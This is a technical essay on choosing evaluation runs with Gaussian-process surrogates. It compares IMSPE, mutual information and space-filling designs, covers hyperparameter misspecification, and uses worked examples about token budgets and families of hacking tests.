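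In the token-budget example, suppose the team gives equal weight to every budget from x = 1 to x = 5, including those between whole numbers. The variance is highest at x = 5, but the best next run is near x = 4.4, or roughly 240 million tokens. It would lower IMSPE by 0.23, compared with 0.18 for a run at x = 5.

Designs for real problems show the same pattern. In one of Leatherman and colleagues' designs, which has 30 runs and three inputs scaled from 0 to 1, every run lies between 0.06 and 0.94 on all three inputs. *Model-based Design for GPs* compares ALC with the maximum-variance rule on a function of two inputs, starting from the same 12 runs and continuing to 100. The two rules ended with about the same prediction error, but ALC reached it sooner because the maximum-variance rule placed many of its early runs on the boundary. The test suited ALC, since the function is almost flat near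 the boundary and does all its interesting variation in the interior.

The closed formula doesn't cover irregular regions or unequal weights. In those cases, a planner can average the variance over a reference set of inputs, drawn so that important ones appear more often. *Model-based Design for GPs* warns that using a regular grid can shift runs back towards the boundary, because a large share of the grid's points lie there. A team with a written list of 300 tests doesn't have this problem, because it can sum the variance exactly over the list.

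### Repeating a test or trying a new one

The gain formula also applies to inputs the team has already tested, so it can compare a repeat with a new test. Write r(x) for the noise variance at x, which may now differ between inputs, and C(x) for the weighted average of the squared covariances between x and the targets. The gain is then C(x)/(v(x) + r(x)). If the best available repeat has a gain of G*, Binois and colleagues' condition says that repeating is the better choice when, at every untested input,

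r(x) ≥ C(x)/G* − v(x)

In the example with four equally weighted targets, the best repeat is x = 3, with a gain of 0.018. The team should repeat it instead of testing a new input only if the noise variance is at least 2.3 at x = 2, 5.8 at x = 4 and 3.0 at x = 5. The assumed variance is 0.1, so a new test is clearly better. Repeating a test makes more sense when new inputs are much noisier, or when the team has covered the input space so well that no new input would add much. If the noise is the same everywhere, Binois and colleagues find that repeats occur mostly at the edges of the input space.

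The one-step rule doesn't account for the possibility of repeating a new input later. Binois and colleagues therefore compare sequences of several runs. One sequence starts with the new input followed by repeats, and the others start with one or more repeats before the new input. If the best sequence starts with a repeat, the next run is a repeat. They use their surrogate to estimate how the noise varies across inputs as the results come in.

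They compared five strategies on 1,000 simulated problems with one input. Each problem allowed 200 runs, and the noise was on average as large as the signal. Choosing runs one at a time by IMSPE, with a surrogate that learned how the noise varied, gave the most accurate predictions. With a surrogate that assumed constant noise, choosing runs one at a time was not significantly better than using a fixed, evenly spaced grid. This fits the earlier result that a team can plan every run in advance if the hyperparameters are known and the noise is constant. If the team has to learn where the noise is greatest, it has a reason to see early results before choosing later runs.

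The best amount of repetition varied between problems. On a single test function with 500 runs, looking four steps ahead used only 60 distinct inputs and had a typical error of 0.015, while a version that almost never repeated a run had an error of 0.081. In an epidemic simulation with two inputs, also with 500 runs, more repetition hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions but improved the estimates of their uncertainty. It also cut computing time from 812 seconds to under 300, because the matrices grow with the number of distinct inputs rather than the number of runs. In an inventory simulation with relatively little noise, strategies that repeated less were more accurate, and aiming for five runs per input left too much of the space unexplored.

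Researchers can run these simulators hundreds or thousands of times. The inventory study used about 500 runs just to get started. A team with only 20 runs cannot learn how noisy each of its tests is, so it would have to guess r(x) from experience with similar tests, and the condition for repeating a test is only as reliable as that guess.

### When the surrogate is wrong

IMSPE measures the surrogate's predicted error, which may be far from its actual error. In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan split the expected squared error into three parts: the noise in the results, the squared bias of the predictions, and the variance of the predictions. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average prediction over the data sets the team might have collected. Cohn and colleagues choose runs to minimise the variance, and explicitly assume that the bias is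 negligible.

The assumption can fail badly. Suppose the team in the token-budget example assumes a lengthscale of 2 when the true one is ½. After the tests at x = 1 and x = 3, the surrogate's variance at x = 2 is 0.09, so another test there looks almost worthless. But the true expected squared error of the prediction there is 1.31, which is worse than the error of 1 the team would get by ignoring both tests and predicting the average. Changing the weights over the targets would not reveal the problem, because every variance in the sum comes from the same wrong surrogate.

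A partial remedy is to average IMSPE over plausible hyperparameters as well as over inputs. Leatherman and colleagues tried this and also tested whether ordinary IMSPE designs still work when the planner has guessed the hyperparameters wrongly. They compared four IMSPE designs for fixed lengthscales, four that averaged IMSPE over a range of lengthscales, and two space-filling designs, which spread the runs evenly without using a surrogate. They fixed all the designs in advance and tested them on 280 artificial surfaces for each number of inputs, in seven groups of 40 that differed in how quickly the surface varied. After each set of runs, they estimated the surrogate's lengthscales from the results, as a planner would in practice.

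The recommended design assumes a lengthscale of about two-thirds of each input's range. The table compares it with whichever space-filling design did better in each group. Each error shown is the 75th percentile of the mean squared error, so a quarter of the surfaces had larger errors.

| Runs and inputs | Groups where the IMSPE design had the lower error | Errors on quickly varying surfaces (IMSPE, space-filling) | Errors on slowly varying surfaces (IMSPE, space-filling) |
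|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, 2 inputs | 7 of 7 | 2.64, 2.91 | 0.043, 0.059 |
| 15 runs, 3 inputs | 5 of 7 | 9.08, 10.38 | 5.25, 5.31 |
| 30 runs, 3 inputs | 6 of 7 | 2.52, 2.17 | 0.024, 0.053 |
| 16 runs, 5 inputs | 6 of 7 | 9.61, 12.83 | 4.18, 4.45 |

The IMSPE design had the lower error in 24 of the 28 comparisons, with a median reduction of about 12%. It did well even on surfaces that varied much faster than assumed, although the largest relative gains came where the assumption was right or nearly right. Averaging over hyperparameters didn't reliably help. The design that gave equal weight to almost every possible correlation did worse overall than the other IMSPE designs, and the averaged designs took at least 200 times as long to compute as the ordinary ones. A design based on some inputs mattering more than others predicted well when that was true, but was risky otherwise.

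IMSPE had advantages in this comparison that it would not have in a real evaluation. Leatherman and colleagues picked the recommended design after seeing how all ten performed, and the results had no noise. The surfaces also came from the same family of Gaussian processes as the surrogate, so only the lengthscales could be wrong. In a real evaluation, an AI system's score might jump at some token budget, which a smooth kernel does not allow for.

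Both kinds of design predicted the quickly varying surfaces poorly with 15 runs and three inputs, or 16 runs and five. Their squared errors were about 9 or 10, or larger. The process that generated the surfaces had a variance of 10, so even an error of 9 or 10 is hardly better than predicting the average everywhere. A team with 20 tests and several inputs could have the same problem, and choosing its tests by IMSPE would then improve its poor predictions only slightly.

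## When the two criteria choose differently

A team can calculate both criteria from the same surrogate, and the two criteria often select the same test. In the token-budget example, with targets at x = 1 to 4, EPIG and IMSPE both rank a run at x = 4 above one at x = 2, and a run at x = 5 below either. The criteria are more likely to rank tests differently when some targets are much more uncertain than others, or when several targets measure nearly the same thing.

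### Adding variances or multiplying ratios

Let Σ₀ be the covariance matrix of the n* targets before a run and Σ₁ the matrix after it. The two criteria are

fall in IMSPE = tr(Σ₀ − Σ₁) / n*

MI = ½ ln( |Σ₀| / |Σ₁| )

The trace of a covariance matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, and the determinant is their product. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one combination of the targets, and these combinations are uncorrelated. IMSPE therefore adds up absolute reductions in variance, while MI multiplies proportional reductions and takes the logarithm. Halving a variance of 4 lowers the trace by 2, and halving a variance of 0.04 lowers it by 0.02, but each gives 0.35 nats of information.

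*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) compares selection by the entropy of the targets with selection by their total variance, and notes that only entropy accounts for the dependence between targets. IMSPE uses the covariance between a candidate and each target, but not the covariances among the targets, because the trace includes only the diagonal of the targets' covariance matrix.

With a single Gaussian target, the two criteria always choose the same run. If the target has variance v and a run would lower that variance by d, the run's mutual information with the target is −½ ln(1 − d/v). Since v is the same for every candidate, the run with the largest d also has the largest mutual information. For example, a team that cares only about performance at a billion tokens can use either criterion.

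With several targets, the choice of criterion depends on how the team will score its predictions. IMSPE fits if the team will average the squared errors. Predictive MI fits if the team will use the logarithm of the joint probability density that the surrogate assigns to the target results, because predictive MI is the expected improvement in that score.

The logarithmic score makes it hard to give some targets more weight than others. MI doesn't depend on the scale of the results, so multiplying one target's results by ten would leave MI unchanged. Experimenters can set priorities among targets through IMSPE's weights or EPIG's target distribution, but joint MI has no corresponding setting.

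### Ten copies of a test and one unusual test

Suppose a team wants to predict the results of eleven hacking tests. Ten are reworded versions of the same task, so their true scores are perfectly correlated, each with variance 1. The eleventh is unrelated to them, and its true score has variance 2. The noise variance is 1, and the team can do only one run.

Running any of the ten copies halves the variance of all ten, which lowers the total variance by 5. Running the unusual test lowers its variance from 2 to 0.67, which lowers the total by only 1.33. IMSPE therefore selects a copy. The table shows what each version of MI selects.

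| Criterion | Run a copy | Run the unusual test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in total variance (IMSPE × 11) | 5.00 | 1.33 | Copy |
| MI with the true scores (nats) | 0.347 | 0.549 | Unusual test |
| MI with new, noisy results (nats) | 0.303 | 0.294 | Copy, narrowly |
| EPIG, with noisy results (nats) | 0.131 | 0.027 | Copy |

The ten true scores amount to a single unknown number, so MI with the true scores counts them once. Running a copy halves that number's variance and gives ½ ln 2 nats, however many copies there are. Running the unusual test cuts its variance to a third and gives ½ ln 3 nats. (The determinant of perfectly correlated scores is zero, so the formula with determinants cannot be used here. The figures come from asking instead how much the true scores would reveal about the run.)

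The third row concerns the results the team would see if it ran each of the eleven tests once more. One new result from the unusual test is a noisy measure of its true score, so only 54% of the information about that score carries over to the prediction. The noise in ten new results from the copies largely averages out, so 87% carries over. The choice now depends on the number of copies. With eight, the two options tie exactly on predictive MI, and with fewer it selects the unusual test. IMSPE prefers a copy with as few as three.

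Like IMSPE, EPIG counts the copies ten times. A team that calls its rule "mutual information" should therefore say whether the information is about true scores or future results, and whether the rule treats the targets jointly or one by one.

As with the earlier choice between EPIG and joint MI, which test to run depends on why there are ten copies. If the copies reflect how often users set the task, the team should run one of them, but if the task was merely easy to reword, it should probably run the unusual test.

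Joint MI has a clearer advantage with the previous section's 300 tests, where IMSPE assigned all 20 runs to the ten families and none to the ten unusual tests. Predictive MI gives 1.18 nats for the first run in a family, 0.88 for an unusual test and 0.31 for a second run in the same family. It would therefore select one test from each family and then all ten unusual tests, without the team having to adjust any weights.

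MI with the true scores would make the same choices, for a simpler reason. *Transductive Active Learning* points out that when every candidate is also a target, this MI reduces to the information a run gives about its own true score. If noise is equal across runs, maximizing that information is the same as following the maximum-variance rule. The criterion therefore ignores how much a run reveals about other tests, even though it was meant to account for dependence between targets.

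Using MI with the true scores can also push tests back to the boundary. When the team in the token-budget example weighted every budget from x = 1 to x = 5 equally, IMSPE selected a run near x = 4.4. MI with the true scores over the same range would select x = 5, where the variance is highest.

### Small updates and "local equivalence"

Zhu and Hainy prove a theorem that connects predictive MI with IMSPE for Gaussian results and fixed hyperparameters. Let λmax and λmin be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ₀, which here includes the noise in the target results. As the change made by a run becomes small compared with Σ₀, the ratio of MI to the fall in IMSPE approaches a number C, where

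n* / (2λmax) ≤ C ≤ n* / (2λmin)

The proof starts by expressing the change as a proportion of the existing uncertainty:

B = Σ₀^(−½) (Σ₀ − Σ₁) Σ₀^(−½)

MI is exactly −½ Σ ln(1 − τᵢ), where the τᵢ are the eigenvalues of B. For small τ, −ln(1 − τ) is close to τ, so MI is close to ½ Σ τᵢ = ½ tr(Σ₀⁻¹(Σ₀ − Σ₁)). The error is at most ½ Σ τᵢ² when every τᵢ is below ½, and it becomes negligible as the updates shrink. The fall in IMSPE contains tr(Σ₀ − Σ₁), the same trace without Σ₀⁻¹. Including Σ₀⁻¹ multiplies each part of the change by a factor between 1/λmax and 1/λmin, which gives the two bounds.

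Zhu and Hainy's conclusion that maximising MI becomes "locally equivalent" to maximising the fall in IMSPE would follow if C were the same for every candidate, but C depends on which targets a run informs. For example, two independent targets might have results with variances of 4 and 0.25. If one candidate would lower the first variance by 0.01 and another would lower the second by the same amount, IMSPE ranks them equally, but MI is 0.00125 nats for the first candidate and 0.0204 for the second, about 16 times as much. The values of C for these candidates lie almost exactly at the theorem's bounds of 0.25 and 4.

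The two criteria can rank the candidates in opposite orders. If the first candidate lowered its target's variance by 0.02 instead, it would score twice as high as the other under IMSPE, but the other would score eight times as high under MI. If one unit is 10 percentage points, the standard deviations of the two targets are 20 points and 5 points. A team using MI would therefore refine the prediction that is already fairly good, which is sensible only if someone needs the extra precision.

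For a single run, the size of the update doesn't affect the ranking at all. By the matrix version of the earlier update formula, one run changes the covariance by ccᵀ/(v + r), where c lists the covariances between the run and the targets, and v and r are again the run's posterior variance and noise variance. B then has only one eigenvalue above zero, and

MI = −½ ln(1 − τ), where τ = cᵀΣ₀⁻¹c / (v + r)

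This formula is exact. MI always increases with τ, so MI ranks runs by cᵀΣ₀⁻¹c/(v + r), while IMSPE ranks them by cᵀc/(v + r). Whether the updates are large or small, these two ranking expressions differ only by the matrix Σ₀⁻¹.

Smaller updates can even make the two criteria disagree. In the example with eleven tests, predictive MI and IMSPE both selected a copy. Suppose the team can only do a very unreliable run, with a noise variance of 99, but still wants to predict results that have a noise variance of 1. A copy would reduce the total variance by 0.100 and the unusual test would reduce it by 0.040, so IMSPE would still select a copy. Predictive MI would be 0.0046 nats for a copy and 0.0066 nats for the unusual test, so it would select the unusual test instead.

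The two rankings converge when the eigenvalues of Σ₀ are nearly equal. If one run lowers IMSPE by more than λmax/λmin times as much as another, MI must also rank it higher. A team can calculate this ratio before choosing a criterion. With the eleven tests and a noise variance of 1, the ratio is 11, so the 3.75-fold difference in IMSPE reduction between the two runs is too small to determine how MI will rank them.

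Noise in the target results makes the eigenvalues proportionally closer, because it adds the same amount to each. If the noise variance were 100 for both the run and the targets, the eigenvalues would range only from 100 to 110. Predictive MI would then favor a copy over the unusual test by a factor of 2.3, close to IMSPE's factor of 2.5. MI with the true scores would still favor the unusual test, because the true scores contain no noise.

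This is probably the best defence of Zhu and Hainy's phrase. Late in a long series of experiments, the surrogate has learned most of the true function, and noise accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty about new results. The updates are also small at that stage, but the criteria agree because of the noise. A team with 20 runs may never reach that stage, and Zhu and Hainy say the criteria can lead to quite different designs in the early rounds.

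### Comparisons with a known surrogate

In *Mercer kernels and integrated variance experimental design*, Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2015) compared IMSPE designs with designs based on MI and entropy. They drew 1,000 functions from a GP on a disc, fitted the same GP to almost noise-free results at the chosen points, and measured the prediction error. The IMSPE designs had clearly lower errors than the others. The same was true on a five-dimensional ball and on an irregular region with a hole.

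This is weaker evidence for IMSPE than it seems. Gorodetsky and Marzouk acknowledge that IMSPE should be expected to do best when all the points are optimised together, because it measures the average squared error over functions drawn from the assumed GP. IMSPE also did better when they added points one at a time, which is more informative because a one-step rule need not find the best complete set. But they searched only 200 possible locations for the MI designs, and the whole region for the IMSPE designs. They report that small changes to the number of locations made no qualitative difference. Their MI criterion also measured information about untested locations, so the comparison doesn't tell us how predictive MI would have done.

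On the disc, a space-filling design that ignored the surrogate had errors similar to those of the one-step IMSPE designs. When the function was periodic, the space-filling design did worse than all the surrogate-based designs because it did not use the kernel's information about how a result at one point predicts results at distant points.

In a similar comparison by Beck and Guillas, greedy MI and the one-step IMSPE rule performed about equally well. The maximum-variance rule did worst, partly because it put most of its tests on the boundary. Beck and Guillas used one function drawn from a GP on a regular 21-by-21 grid, allowed tests at 121 of the points, measured errors at the other 320, and averaged the results over ten pairs of starting points. The regular grid probably helped MI, since irregular grids had distorted its scores in Beck and Guillas's other examples.

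Complete designs chosen by the two criteria also look much alike. *Model-based Design for GPs* shows two 25-run designs for two inputs, one chosen for maximum entropy and the other for minimum IMSPE. Both spread the runs out, and the main difference is that the IMSPE design avoids the boundary. When the surrogate is right and every part of the input space matters equally, the choice between sensible criteria may affect the result less than you would expect from their formulas.

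### Three problems in which the surrogate has to learn

Zhu and Hainy tested the rules in a harder setting, in which the surrogate combined runs of an imperfect simulator with a few physical experiments and had to learn its hyperparameters. Each rule chose further physical experiments from a fixed list. They tried fixed-order and adaptive versions of MI and IMSPE, as well as the maximin rule, a space-filling method that picks the candidate farthest from its nearest tested neighbour.

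Zhu and Hainy's own proposal, MI–CX, multiplies predictive MI by a score for local complexity. For each candidate, the program takes the surrogate's predictions at several nearby points, fits a straight line or flat surface to them, and averages the squared deviations from the fit. It then ranks the remaining candidates by this average and rescales the ranks to run from 0 to 1. A candidate with high MI therefore scores well only if the predicted response bends sharply around it. Unlike posterior variance, the complexity score depends on the results so far, so they used only an adaptive version of MI–CX.

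The three problems were:

- **One-dimensional:** a smooth curve with rapid oscillations in one part of the range, which the simulator missed. The surrogate started with 7 physical observations, and each rule chose 15 more from 160 candidates.
- **Plume:** the concentration of a contaminant drifting downwind along a winding path. There were 20 initial sensor readings, and each rule placed 30 more sensors at 600 possible locations.
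- **Duffing oscillator:** how far a driven spring swings when it gets stiffer as it stretches, depending on the frequency and strength of the driving force and on the spring's basic stiffness. There were 8 initial observations, and each rule chose 40 more from 864 candidates.

Zhu and Hainy ran every method with ten random seeds and averaged each of two measures over the seeds. These were the mean squared error (MSE) of the predictions and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole predicted distribution. The CRPS is the average distance between random draws from the prediction and the true value, minus half the average distance between two such draws. It penalises predictions that are wrong, too confident or too vague. Lower is better for both measures. The table gives the values after the final run, with the MSE for the plume multiplied by 10,000.

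| Rule | 1-D: MSE | 1-D: CRPS | Plume: MSE | Plume: CRPS | Duffing: MSE | Duffing: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new runs | 0.1638 | 0.2089 | 47.3 | 0.0356 | 0.1694 | 0.2027 |
| MI, fixed order | 0.0288 | 0.1092 | 9.7 | 0.0193 | 0.0517 | 0.1473 |
| MI, adaptive | 0.0169 | 0.0771 | 6.0 | **0.0161** | 0.0268 | 0.0997 |
| IMSPE, fixed order | 0.0443 | 0.0987 | 15.1 | 0.0211 | 0.0261 | 0.0982 |
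| IMSPE, adaptive | 0.1084 | 0.2215 | 8.8 | 0.0176 | 0.0257 | **0.0842** |
| Maximin | 0.0860 | 0.1792 | 5.5 | 0.0177 | 0.0201 | 0.1041 |
| MI–CX, adaptive | **0.0085** | **0.0640** | **4.0** | 0.0253 | **0.0158** | 0.0974 |

MI–CX had the lowest MSE in all three problems, but in the plume problem its CRPS was the worst in the table apart from the starting value. It had concentrated its sensors along the winding path and left more uncertainty elsewhere. A team that needs reliable error bars as well as good central predictions might therefore prefer adaptive MI for the plume problem. The complexity score on its own had an MSE at least 1.7 times that of adaptive MI in each problem.

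Adaptive MI beat adaptive IMSPE on both MSE and CRPS in the one-dimensional and plume problems. In the Duffing problem, IMSPE had a slightly lower MSE than MI and the best CRPS of any method. IMSPE is designed to reduce squared error, so its two losses on MSE are surprising. They probably occurred because the surrogate's variances were poor estimates of its actual errors. Zhu and Hainy's version of MI also counts what a run would teach about the hyperparameters, while their IMSPE averages over the current uncertainty about them but doesn't count reducing it as a benefit.

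Adaptation didn't always help. In the one-dimensional problem, adaptive IMSPE ended with more than twice the MSE of the fixed order, and its final CRPS was worse than before it had run any new experiments. The final figures also depend heavily on when the runs stopped. After 12 runs, adaptive IMSPE had an MSE of 0.0185 and adaptive MI had an MSE of 0.1095. Three runs later, the two values had almost exactly swapped, so stopping at 12 runs would have led to the opposite conclusion about which rule was better.

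The ten seeds also don't seem to be ten independent trials. In the plume problem, adaptive MI's average MSE fell by 77% in round 22 alone. Such a large fall in the average suggests that most of the repeats found the same feature in that round. Zhu and Hainy report averages without a measure of spread, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gaps in the table would appear again if the study were repeated.

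All three problems also suit MI–CX, because much of the difficulty in each lies in a region where the response bends sharply, and MI–CX targets such regions. The results show that the hybrid can help when the surrogate has enough data to find the bends. With less data, it could do harm, because a GP's predictions return to a flat average far from any test, and a region could get a low complexity score just because it is untested.

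In the Duffing problem, choosing a run in the fixed order took about 5 seconds with MI and 0.02 seconds with IMSPE, so a team could easily calculate both scores for every candidate and check whether they lead to different choices.

Maximin finished with a lower MSE than either adaptive MI or adaptive IMSPE in both the plume and Duffing problems, although it uses no surrogate to choose its runs. After 20 runs, it was ahead in the plume problem, with an MSE of 13.4 on the table's scale compared with about 36 for both adaptive rules, but behind in the Duffing problem, with 0.077 compared with 0.062 for MI and 0.047 for IMSPE. Spreading the tests out may therefore be a serious alternative to both criteria for a team with 20 runs and an unreliable surrogate.

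## The case for spreading tests out while the model is still unreliable

Mutual information and IMSPE both depend on the surrogate's posterior variance, and early in a series of tests that variance is mostly an assumption. Many practitioners therefore choose their first tests without the surrogate, either at random or with a space-filling design, and switch to a criterion later. In *Model-based Design for GPs*, Robert Gramacy warns that a design optimised for a badly guessed surrogate can be "optimally pathological", preventing the team from learning what it got wrong. He recommends a space-filling design when a team knows little about how the results vary. Machine-learning researchers call the difficulty of choosing tests with so little data the cold-start problem, and it also arises in trials with robots and language models.

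### Lengthscales that are too long or too short

In the token-budget example, the team has tested x = 1 and x = 3. Suppose it cares equally about all five budgets from x = 1 to x = 5. The table shows the surrogate's estimates of its own errors under three assumed lengthscales.

| Assumed lengthscale | Variance at x = 2, 4, 5 | IMSPE now | Fall in IMSPE from a run at x = 2, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
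| ½ | 0.97, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.175, 0.182, 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.66, 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.079, 0.197, 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.14, 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.013, 0.054, 0.064 |

With a lengthscale of 4, the surrogate's estimated error is low everywhere, even at a billion tokens. If the true lengthscale is ½, the expected squared error there is 2.19, about eight times the surrogate's estimate of 0.27. A team that planned to stop testing once IMSPE was low would stop far too early.

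With a lengthscale of ½, every untested budget looks almost equally uncertain, and the best run beats the worst by only 6%. Predictive MI also barely varies, from 1.24 to 1.26 bits across the three runs. The criteria therefore give the team little reason to prefer one untested budget over another. A lengthscale that is too short is usually less harmful than one that is too long, because the team still tests new inputs, much as it would if it chose them at random.

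Estimating the lengthscale from the first results doesn't always solve the problem. Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, point out that a small data set often has two good explanations. One is a short lengthscale with little noise, where the surrogate follows every rise and fall in the results. The other is a long lengthscale with a lot of noise, where the surrogate is smoother and most of the variation is put down to chance. They can lead to very different choices of the next test.

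Choosing the wrong explanation can start a feedback loop. Gramacy's example is a function of two inputs that is close to zero except for bumps in one quadrant. If the 12 starting tests miss the bumps, the surrogate may settle on a long lengthscale and high noise. Its variance is then highest at the edges, so the maximum-variance rule picks points there. The results at those points are close to zero, which seems to confirm the long lengthscale, and the rule almost never returns to the interior.

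Gramacy prevents most of these failures by capping the lengthscale until there are 25 results, though an unlucky start can still cause the loop. Other remedies are a larger starting set and the one-step IMSPE rule, which tends to avoid the edges.

### When plausible settings disagree

Instead of relying on one estimate, a team can keep many hyperparameter settings and weight each by its probability given the results. This is the "fully Bayesian" approach. If setting s has probability pₛ and gives a mean mₛ(x) and a variance vₛ(x), and m̄(x) is the weighted average of the means, the total variance at x is

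Σ pₛ vₛ(x) + Σ pₛ (mₛ(x) − m̄(x))²

The first sum is the average variance within the settings, and the second measures how much their predictions disagree. *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data* (2024) uses the total of the two as the uncertainty of the GPs in its comparisons.

The IMSPE that Zhu and Hainy use averages the posterior variances over the settings, so it contains only the first sum. Their predictive MI uses the full mixture of predictions, so it also includes the disagreement. The choice between the two criteria can therefore change which test a team runs.

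For example, suppose two settings are equally probable, and the team wants to predict two unrelated tests, A and B, each with a noise variance of 0.1. For test A, one setting extends an upward trend and predicts a score of 2, while the other returns to the average and predicts 0. For test B, both settings predict 0.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within each setting | 0.30 | 0.50 |
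| Variance from disagreement | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Total variance | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Expected fall in within-setting variance if run | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Expected fall in total variance if run | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Predictive MI (bits) | 1.35 | 0.86 |

MI selects test A, which the team knows much less about, but Zhu and Hainy's IMSPE selects test B. An IMSPE based on total variance would also select test A, so the problem comes from how their version averages variance, not from squared error itself. A team that uses fully Bayesian IMSPE should check which variance its software averages.

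Using the total variance makes planning harder. A result from test A changes the probabilities of the two settings, so the planner has to simulate possible results to find the expected fall in variance, and can no longer fix the whole order of tests in advance.

Leaving out the disagreement between settings matters most in the early rounds, because it usually shrinks as results accumulate. In the token-budget example, suppose the lengthscale is either ½ or 2, with equal probability before testing. After results of −0.4 at x = 1 and 0.8 at x = 3, the probabilities are still close, at 55% and 45%. At x = 4, the shorter lengthscale predicts 0.10 and the longer one predicts 0.82, and this disagreement adds 0.13 to an average within-setting variance of 0.66. At x = 2, it adds less than 0.01.

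Riis and colleagues tested rules based on each part of the variance. They used six simulators with one to six inputs, started each series with three tests, and repeated it ten times. For each rule, they measured the prediction error over the whole series and compared it with the error of the ordinary maximum-variance rule, which uses a single estimate of the hyperparameters.

| Rule | Average change in error | Best and worst simulator |
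|---|---|---|
| Highest total variance | −12% | −20%, −3% |
| Most disagreement between means | −9% | −36%, +9% |
| Highest average variance within settings | −5% | −16%, +1% |
| Most information about the hyperparameters | +49% | +4%, +133% |

The rule based on total variance was the only one that improved on the ordinary rule for every simulator. Choosing tests only for their information about the hyperparameters made predictions worse on all six, so learning the lengthscale is useful only as far as it improves predictions. These results support keeping several settings, but Riis and colleagues didn't include IMSPE, predictive MI or a space-filling design in the comparison, so we can't tell whether a team that keeps several settings can skip the space-filling start.

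### Which tests to run first

Teams that start without the surrogate still have to decide how to spread out their tests. A maximin design keeps the tests as far apart as possible. A Latin hypercube divides the range of each input variable into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice, so that no variable's range has large gaps. Both seem sensible for putting a test near every possible input.

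Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, argue that such designs are poor for learning the lengthscale. To find out how quickly correlation fades, a team needs pairs of tests at different distances, including short ones. A maximin design is built to exclude short distances, which biases the estimate towards long lengthscales. Overestimating the lengthscale is more dangerous than underestimating it, as the example with a lengthscale of 4 showed.

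They checked this by simulating results with known lengthscales and trying to recover those lengthscales from as few as 8 tests (for two inputs) and as many as 128 (for six). With up to five inputs, purely random designs did about as well as Latin hypercubes, and both clearly beat maximin. With six inputs, maximin did better than both because it pushes tests into the corners, and the corners of a six-dimensional box lie at many different distances from one another.

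Zhang and colleagues then built designs with a chosen mix of distances between tests. Their program starts with random tests and moves one at a time, keeping each move that brings the distances closer to the target mix. They first tried an even spread of distances from the shortest to the longest, which did worse than random designs. A mix with many short to middling distances and few very long ones did better than random. They also made a hybrid, a Latin hypercube that matches this mix as closely as possible.

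In a second experiment, they started with 8 tests and let the maximum-variance rule choose 56 more, on essentially the same function as in Gramacy's example. Over 1,000 repetitions, the random and varied-distance starts led to far lower errors than maximin or an ordinary Latin hypercube. Maximin rarely recovered, even though the program re-estimated the lengthscale after every test. For the first few tests, the hybrid did better than the random or purely distance-based starts, because with so little data, well-placed tests matter more than a good lengthscale.

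This is strong evidence that the first 8 tests can affect the results of the next 56, but it probably overstates the danger for a team using IMSPE. A long lengthscale and the maximum-variance rule reinforce each other unusually strongly with this function, and the one-step IMSPE rule might have recovered more often.

The advice also applies to a written list of tests, such as the earlier 300 hacking tests in ten families. Starting with one test from each family would cover the list well, but it would give the team no evidence about whether tests in the same family give similar results. The team's plan to run only one or two tests from each family depends on that similarity. Running two tests from one or two of the families would provide some evidence about it.

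A small number of tests limits how well any initial design can estimate lengthscales. Zhang and colleagues mention an old rule of thumb from geostatistics that each band of distances should contain at least 30 pairs of observations. Eight tests make only 28 pairs, too few for one band, and 20 tests make 190, enough for six. Later work raised the requirement because pairs of nearby observations carry partly redundant information. Zhang and colleagues also estimated a single lengthscale for all the inputs. A team that wants separate lengthscales for the task, the scaffold and the token budget has to estimate more parameters from the same pairs.

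Choosing the first tests specifically to learn the hyperparameters can leave whole regions untested. When Gramacy tries this with Fisher information, which here measures how precisely the next result is expected to determine the lengthscale, the chosen tests form clumps, and the prediction error varies widely between repetitions, depending on whether a clump happens to land on the bumps. Gramacy suggests using Fisher information first and then switching to the one-step IMSPE rule, but even the first stage needs an initial guess of the lengthscale.

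Krause and Guestrin also start by learning the kernel's parameters, and their bound on the benefit of adapting depends on how uncertain those parameters are at the start. If two settings are equally probable, finding out which is right provides one bit of information, and a single run of test A in the example above is expected to provide 0.79 bits of that. After that run, the team could plan most of its remaining tests in advance and lose little by doing so. Deciding when to stop exploring on a fixed budget is the hard part in practice, because exploring too cautiously can use up the tests the team needs for good predictions.

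### When no setting is right

The discussion so far has assumed that one of the candidate settings is roughly correct. If the surrogate has the wrong form, better estimates of its hyperparameters may not help, and a team that chooses tests by either criterion can miss the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

For a simple example, suppose the true score is x² for x between 0 and 1, but the team's surrogate is a straight line with an unknown slope and intercept. MI and IMSPE both put half of the tests at x = 0 and half at x = 1, because that determines a line most precisely. With enough tests to average out the noise, the fitted line joins the true scores at the two ends, and its mean squared error is 1/30. If the team had spread the same tests evenly, the fitted line would have been 1/6 lower and its mean squared error would have been 1/180, one sixth as large. More tests at the ends would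 neither reduce the larger error nor reveal the curve.

Statisticians call this active learning bias. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues analysed it in *Characterizing the Robustness of Bayesian Adaptive Experimental Designs to Active Learning Bias* (2022), for linear models whose tests are chosen by expected information gain. The bias was worse when the model was further from the truth, and milder when the model assumed more noise. Slightly overstating the noise may therefore be an easy precaution for a team that doubts its surrogate.

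A GP is much more flexible than a line, but it too can have the wrong form. Riis and colleagues tried a surrogate that assumed constant noise on a simulator whose noise varied across the inputs. The rule based on disagreement between means did badly because it treated noise as disagreement between the settings and kept testing the same region. The rule based on total variance did well because its other component led it to untested places. They also cite Burbidge and colleagues, who warned in 2007 that choosing tests by disagreement can be worse than choosing them at random when the model is misspecified.

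Zhu and Hainy got mixed results with an imperfect simulator, and they conclude that the benefit of adapting depends in a complex way on the physical process, the simulator and the criterion. This conclusion gives a team little help in predicting whether it will benefit from adapting.

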